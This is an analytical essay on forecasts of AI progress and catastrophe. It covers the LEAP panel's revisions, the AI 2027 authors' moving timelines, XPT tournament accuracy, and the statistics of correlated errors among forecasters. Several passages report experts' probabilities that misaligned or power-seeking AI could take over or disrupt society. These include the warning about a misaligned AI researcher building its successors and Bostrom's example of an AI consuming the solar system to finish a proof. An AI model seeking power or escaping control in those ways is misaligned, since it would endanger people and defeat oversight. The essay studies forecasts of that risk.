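Comparisons between surveys often mix changes of mind with changes in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this by asking its LEAP panel the same question in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The question was how much AI would affect society by 2040, and panellists divided their probability among the ten levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on the scale, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

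Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. In 2025, superforecasters most commonly answered that AI would most likely be the technology of a decade, but by 2026 their most common answer was the technology of a century. The share of experts who chose the technology of a century rose from 38% to 53%.

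The averages don't show how much individual answers moved in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

Superforecasters started lower and closed about half the gap with the experts. If they could have foreseen this revision, they should have made it in 2025. A single revision doesn't show that they could have, because everyone on the panel saw the same nine months of progress, and a forecaster can be unlucky once. Todd gives more reason to suspect it. He found that over 18 months almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated progress, and he included himself. A forecaster who repeatedly underestimates AI progress has a reason to raise her next forecast before the news arrives.

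The scale measures how much AI will matter, not how much harm it will do. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. A panellist could raise her expected level because she had become more hopeful, so these revisions are not changes in p(doom).

### When the date moves

The most dramatic revisions of 2026 were also about something other than catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%.

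The group's own forecasts nevertheless moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved only slightly earlier.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed things down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the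 group, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates are weak evidence of a bias. If earlier and later were equally likely each time, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time. The size of the last surprise is stronger evidence. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied for November. The group suspected its model and looked for what was wrong with it, though even a good forecaster will occasionally see something this unlikely happen.

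The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have made many of these updates months earlier. He asked why they had needed METR before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. If he is right, the revisions were predictable, and a rational forecaster would already have made them. He also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

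The summary of the November update gives dates but no new probability of catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether any of this changed their p(doom). It does warn that using a misaligned AI researcher to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position.

A forecaster can come to expect superintelligence sooner without changing her estimate of the overall risk. Suppose she is 95% sure that it will arrive by 2100, and thinks it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, whenever that is. Her estimate of the risk by 2100 is then 19%. If new evidence raises her probability that it arrives by the end of 2028 from 20% to 60%, her estimate of the risk by that date triples, from 4% to 12%. Her estimate for 2100 is still 19%, but she has reason to act much sooner.

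The total probability of catastrophe does change if an early arrival of superintelligence is more dangerous than a late one. Kokotajlo seems to think it is. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* reports that he said on a podcast that he would be much less pessimistic if superintelligence came after 2030. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it arrives before 2030 and 10% if it arrives later. Raising the chance of an early arrival from 30% to 70% then raises the total from 16% to 24%. LEAP's experts apparently reason similarly, since their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress to 2030 as with slow progress.

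Fear that powerful AI will arrive soon can also lower the risk, if it leads governments or companies to act. Three of the concerned participants became less worried for this reason in the months after GPT-4's release. The researchers in Grace's surveys also came to expect powerful AI sooner without becoming more worried.

Some people did give a risk estimate in November. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's response to the AI Futures Project. Shlegeris saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally. His wording covers death and enslavement, but also the side effects of wars or released bioweapons, which most people might survive. Readers would need his earlier estimate for the same events over the same length of time to tell whether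 he had revised it. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano said AI might take over within six to twelve months, which is hard to compare with the 22% Christiano gave in 2023 for a takeover at any time.

Kokotajlo's case would be easier to settle because an interviewer could repeat the question he answered in 2021, when he gave a 65% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

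## Whether experts and generalist forecasters make the same mistakes

One forecaster's mistake has little effect on the average of many forecasts, because people who guess too high tend to cancel out people who guess too low. Averaging can't remove a correlated error, which is a mistake that many forecasters share. If everyone at a company believes the same wrong sales figure, collecting forecasts from more employees won't correct the resulting error.

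### How many opinions a crowd contains

A standard formula shows how much of a crowd's advantage survives when its members share errors. Suppose *n* people make errors with the same variance *σ*², and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the average forecast's error is

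$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With unrelated errors it would be *σ*²/*n*. The group is therefore only as accurate as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For 100 people with a correlation of 0.3, this gives an effective number of 100 ÷ 30.7, or about three. Recruiting another 900 people with the same correlation would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 3.3 here. If the organiser could instead lower the correlation to 0.1, the effective number for the original 100 people would rise to about nine.

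Recruiting different kinds of people can lower the correlation between forecasters' errors. Suppose there are 50 experts and 50 superforecasters, and the errors of any two people in the same group have a correlation of 0.3. If the experts' errors are uncorrelated with the superforecasters', the 100 people count as 6.4 independent forecasters, twice as many as either group alone. If the correlation between an expert's error and a superforecaster's is 0.2, they count as 3.9, so the second group adds much less.

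Nobody can calculate *ρ*, the correlation between forecasters' errors, from their estimates alone. Forecasters who all say 5% may share a mistake, or they may all be right. Their errors will be correlated if they copy one another in an information cascade, or if they rely on the same out-of-date data, even if they have never met. To tell shared mistakes from shared knowledge, a researcher has to compare forecasts with outcomes.

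### Disagreement on top of a shared error

Experts and generalist forecasters can disagree and still make the same mistake. In the 2022 XPT, the median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert predicted $3.50. The actual price was $7.50, so both forecasts were too low by at least $3. Averaging the two forecasts would have given $4.00, which is less accurate than the superforecasters' median.

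Before 2024, a reader could see only the one-dollar gap between the two groups' forecasts. Subtracting one forecast from the other removes any error they share, so the size of the gap doesn't show how large a shared error is. The same is true of the groups' medians for extinction caused by AI, which could both be far too high or far too low. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament to judge how dangerous new technology might be, cites the disagreement as a reason not to assume that the forecasts are right. That is fair, but even if the two groups had agreed, a reader would have needed some other reason to believe them.

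### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

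Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats five-sixths of the others. The participants can't all have made the same errors, or the median would have been no more accurate than the individual forecasts. But two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individuals. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, and it didn't beat the trend method.

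The simple methods had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A method that always predicts more of the same does well on questions like these but would never predict a catastrophe.

The results were different for the four AI questions. Three were about benchmarks (standard sets of test problems): MATH, which covers competition mathematics; MMLU, which has exam questions in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

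| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters more so than the experts. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how fast language models would improve after 2022, so they are closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the four ratios together gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were separate surprises. Errors can be correlated across questions as well as across people, so four misses on one subject are much weaker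 evidence about a forecaster than four misses on unrelated subjects.

The experts made the larger mistake on climate technology. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Together with the hydrogen forecasts, this makes it harder to credit the experts with special insight into AI. They expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and that change came only in AI.

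An earlier experiment found the same pattern on AI. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts of benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the true scores were at the extreme high end of what they had thought possible. Forecasts from the site Metaculus and from Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low even after feedback, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for their error.

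This is consistent with evidence that crowds usually forecast well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted. But the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, so a crowd can be well calibrated on average and still be consistently wrong about one subject.

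### Forecasts for 2025

A later group did better on AI. In a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
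| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

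The median forecast was nearly exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench, 13 points too low for OSWorld and 20 points too low for Cybench. These forecasters had an easier task than the XPT's because they were looking only a year ahead. Some also had very recent news, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers later added the new figure to the question.

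The survey's respondents were also unusual. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In Grace's 2023 survey of researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance in answer to a similar question. So a group far more worried than the average researcher made good forecasts of AI progress, but this doesn't show that their worry is well founded. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

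Their worst forecasts were about what AI would do outside the laboratory. They expected less than half the revenue growth that occurred. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. They correctly expected higher ratings for hacking and for models' ability to act on their own.

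### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP allows a comparison between experts and superforecasters on more recent questions. In 2025 its median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. Todd, who is on the panel, reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026. He had expected 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of that year. His LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public, but the best score was already 53% a year before the deadline.

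The panel's superforecasters are no longer reliably more cautious than its experts. In spring 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon, the length of the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model before the survey closed. Superforecasters and experts had both expected only slightly more progress in the next eight months than occurred in three weeks. For eight-hour tasks, the median superforecaster's date was 2028 and the median expert's was 2030.

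Not every LEAP forecast was too low. Most panellists expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. His own forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

### The Millennium Prize question

The panel's best-known miss is about mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2040. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and a quarter said less than 30%.

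OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A day later, volunteers certified in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it.

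A forecaster who gives 60% to something that happens hasn't obviously made a mistake. Her Brier score is 0.32, better than the 0.5 for saying 50%. The surprise was the date. If the median expert thought the chance was the same every year, 60% over about 15 years means

$$1 - 0.4^{1/15} \approx 6\%$$

for the first year, and the first solution took about a year. Even someone at 81% would have given the first year only about 10%. Experts who expected AI to improve steadily would have put most of their probability in the 2030s, so their figure for the first year would have been lower still.

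Other forecasts were further off. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He writes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Williams (2026) adds in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even after the Navier–Stokes result, LEAP's superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that any other Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

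Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so that last forecast is only weak evidence of poor judgment on its own. But it followed years of underestimates by machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and at least one leading mathematician, despite their different training and evidence.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. If this makes them too slow to expect change, it would explain both why their forecasts for AI in the XPT were low and why they beat the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture. The sceptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, said they assumed the world usually changes slowly.

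But on the XPT's questions as a whole, the method that assumed no change did better than individual forecasters, and most participants would have scored better by trusting base rates more. On the AI questions, the difficulty was choosing which base rate to trust. A forecaster could start from the fact that no AI had ever won a gold medal at the Olympiad, from the rate at which test scores were rising, or from signs that this rate was increasing. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. On Cybench too, some of the forecasters who explained their answers had judged the test to be hard without extending the trend in its scores.

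Todd also found a mistake in his arithmetic. When low scores grow by a steady multiple, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. People with different opinions about AI could easily make the same mistake.

Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) underestimated progress in AI capabilities, so the common suspicion that selection and shared reading make experts expect too much of AI doesn't explain their errors on those forecasts. Both influences may well raise experts' estimates of catastrophe. But if selection brought in people who believed in fast progress, it made the capability forecasts more accurate.

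The AI Digest's respondents are a better group in which to look for the effects of shared reading, because so many of them thought AI might end in disaster. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's main problem by a factor of about three. One would expect that mistake from people whose friends and news feeds are full of the subject, although Epoch AI suspects that many simply picked a small round number. They made a similar mistake on Cybench, a hacking test. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because of the scrutiny this would bring. That is the kind of theory that circulates among people who follow AI policy, and the concern about scrutiny turned out to matter less than they thought.

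Some shared mistakes come from the questionnaire. When LEAP asked what share of American working hours people would spend using generative AI, it told every panellist that the current figure was 2%. That figure came from an early version of an economics paper, and a later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the true figure was 5.7%, which he counts as another underestimate. But those forecasters expected the figure they had seen to double, whereas the rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is only about 40%. If the 4.1% and 5.7% figures are comparable, the panel expected AI use to grow faster than it did, and its forecast was too low because the starting figure was too low.

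The AI Digest's revenue question had a milder version of the same fault. It gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. By December the companies' total was around $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that someone who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion if given the correct starting figure. That is closer to the actual $30.4 billion but still much too low, because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

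These explanations have different consequences for anyone who combines forecasts. If superforecasters expect too little change and experts expect too much, the average of their forecasts should be better than either. If the question contains a wrong number, the error affects both groups and averaging doesn't remove it. If both groups' forecasts are too low, averaging pulls the better forecast towards the worse one. On the XPT's four AI questions, an equal mix of the two groups' forecasts would have given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 17%, compared with 24.6% from the experts alone.

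### From capability to catastrophe

A forecaster who underestimated AI's mathematical ability did not necessarily underestimate the chance that it kills people. The best example of an error about ability leading to an error about risk comes from biology. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), most experts expected AI to reach a specified level of skill no earlier than 2030, but it reached that level in early 2025. Experts and forecasters also thought that AI's recent abilities could make an epidemic two to five times as likely. By their reasoning, anyone who assumed the later date would have underestimated the risk for the years in between by up to a factor of five.

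Estimates of AI catastrophe don't seem to respond to capabilities in this way. After the XPT, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected it in 2047, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. If most of the danger comes from AGI, and superforecasters still think it as dangerous as they did in 2022, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 should have at least tripled, but it rose only from 0.73% to 0.88%.

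This may not reflect a mistake. LEAP counts a system as AGI if it can do non-physical jobs, which is an easier standard than replacing all human labour, and the two groups of superforecasters weren't identical. Superforecasters may also have become more confident that people can control AI. But their estimates of catastrophe may never have depended much on when they expected AGI to arrive. In that case, the accuracy of their forecasts of AI progress would have little effect on the accuracy of those estimates.

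The XPT's data give some support to the view that the two kinds of error are separate. The institute compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The result also weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of the people who were best at predicting others' answers, because part of that case was that such people tend to be accurate on short-range questions.

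However, the accuracy scores mix AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and a person's score on a few dozen questions depends a good deal on luck, which would hide a modest relationship. It is more relevant to compare people who were right about AI progress with people who were wrong about it. As a group, the experts did better than the generalists on AI progress and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, but this is a single comparison between two groups that differ in many other ways.

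A more basic objection is that catastrophe requires much more than capable AI. Someone could have been wrong about every benchmark since 2022 but right about the later steps of Carlsmith's argument, such as whether AI systems would seek power. After the XPT, the gap between experts and superforecasters remained even under the assumption that AGI had arrived.

Benchmarks may not even be a good guide to ordinary effects. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research with millions of lines of code. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. The lack of an effect on employment fits this remark well, but the revenue figures don't, because customers paid far more for AI than even enthusiasts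 had expected.

The Riemann proof set off the same argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because people had named it in advance as a sign of danger. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing equipment in order to prove it. Williams takes the possibility seriously but also raises the opposite one, that the skill needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so the same model might struggle to plan a wedding. He also notes that improving AI systems involves similar mathematical work, so the proof could be a sign of faster progress.

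Bostrom's AI was dangerous because it would do anything to finish the task, and the proof shows only that an AI can finish it. The proof is a good reason for someone who thought machines were decades away from this level to move their dates earlier. It should matter much less to someone whose low estimate rests on the belief that people will keep control of capable machines.

Forecasts of how people respond to AI also matter, but hardly any are on record. The AI Digest's respondents expected more public concern than there was. If forecasters generally count on an alarmed public to force companies and governments to act, and the public becomes alarmed later than they expect, their estimates of catastrophe will be too low even if their forecasts of AI progress are perfect. They could just as easily underestimate the response, which would make their estimates too high. The strong response to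 GPT-4 surprised some of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration.

Nobody has settled whether people who are good at ordinary forecasts are also good at conditional ones, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if AGI arrived by 2030. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) raises the same question about AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best people on traditional questions. He considers it an open problem how quickly their success fades on other types of question.

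The next large set of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who forecast badly. One question is whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he does, both groups will have underestimated AI progress again.
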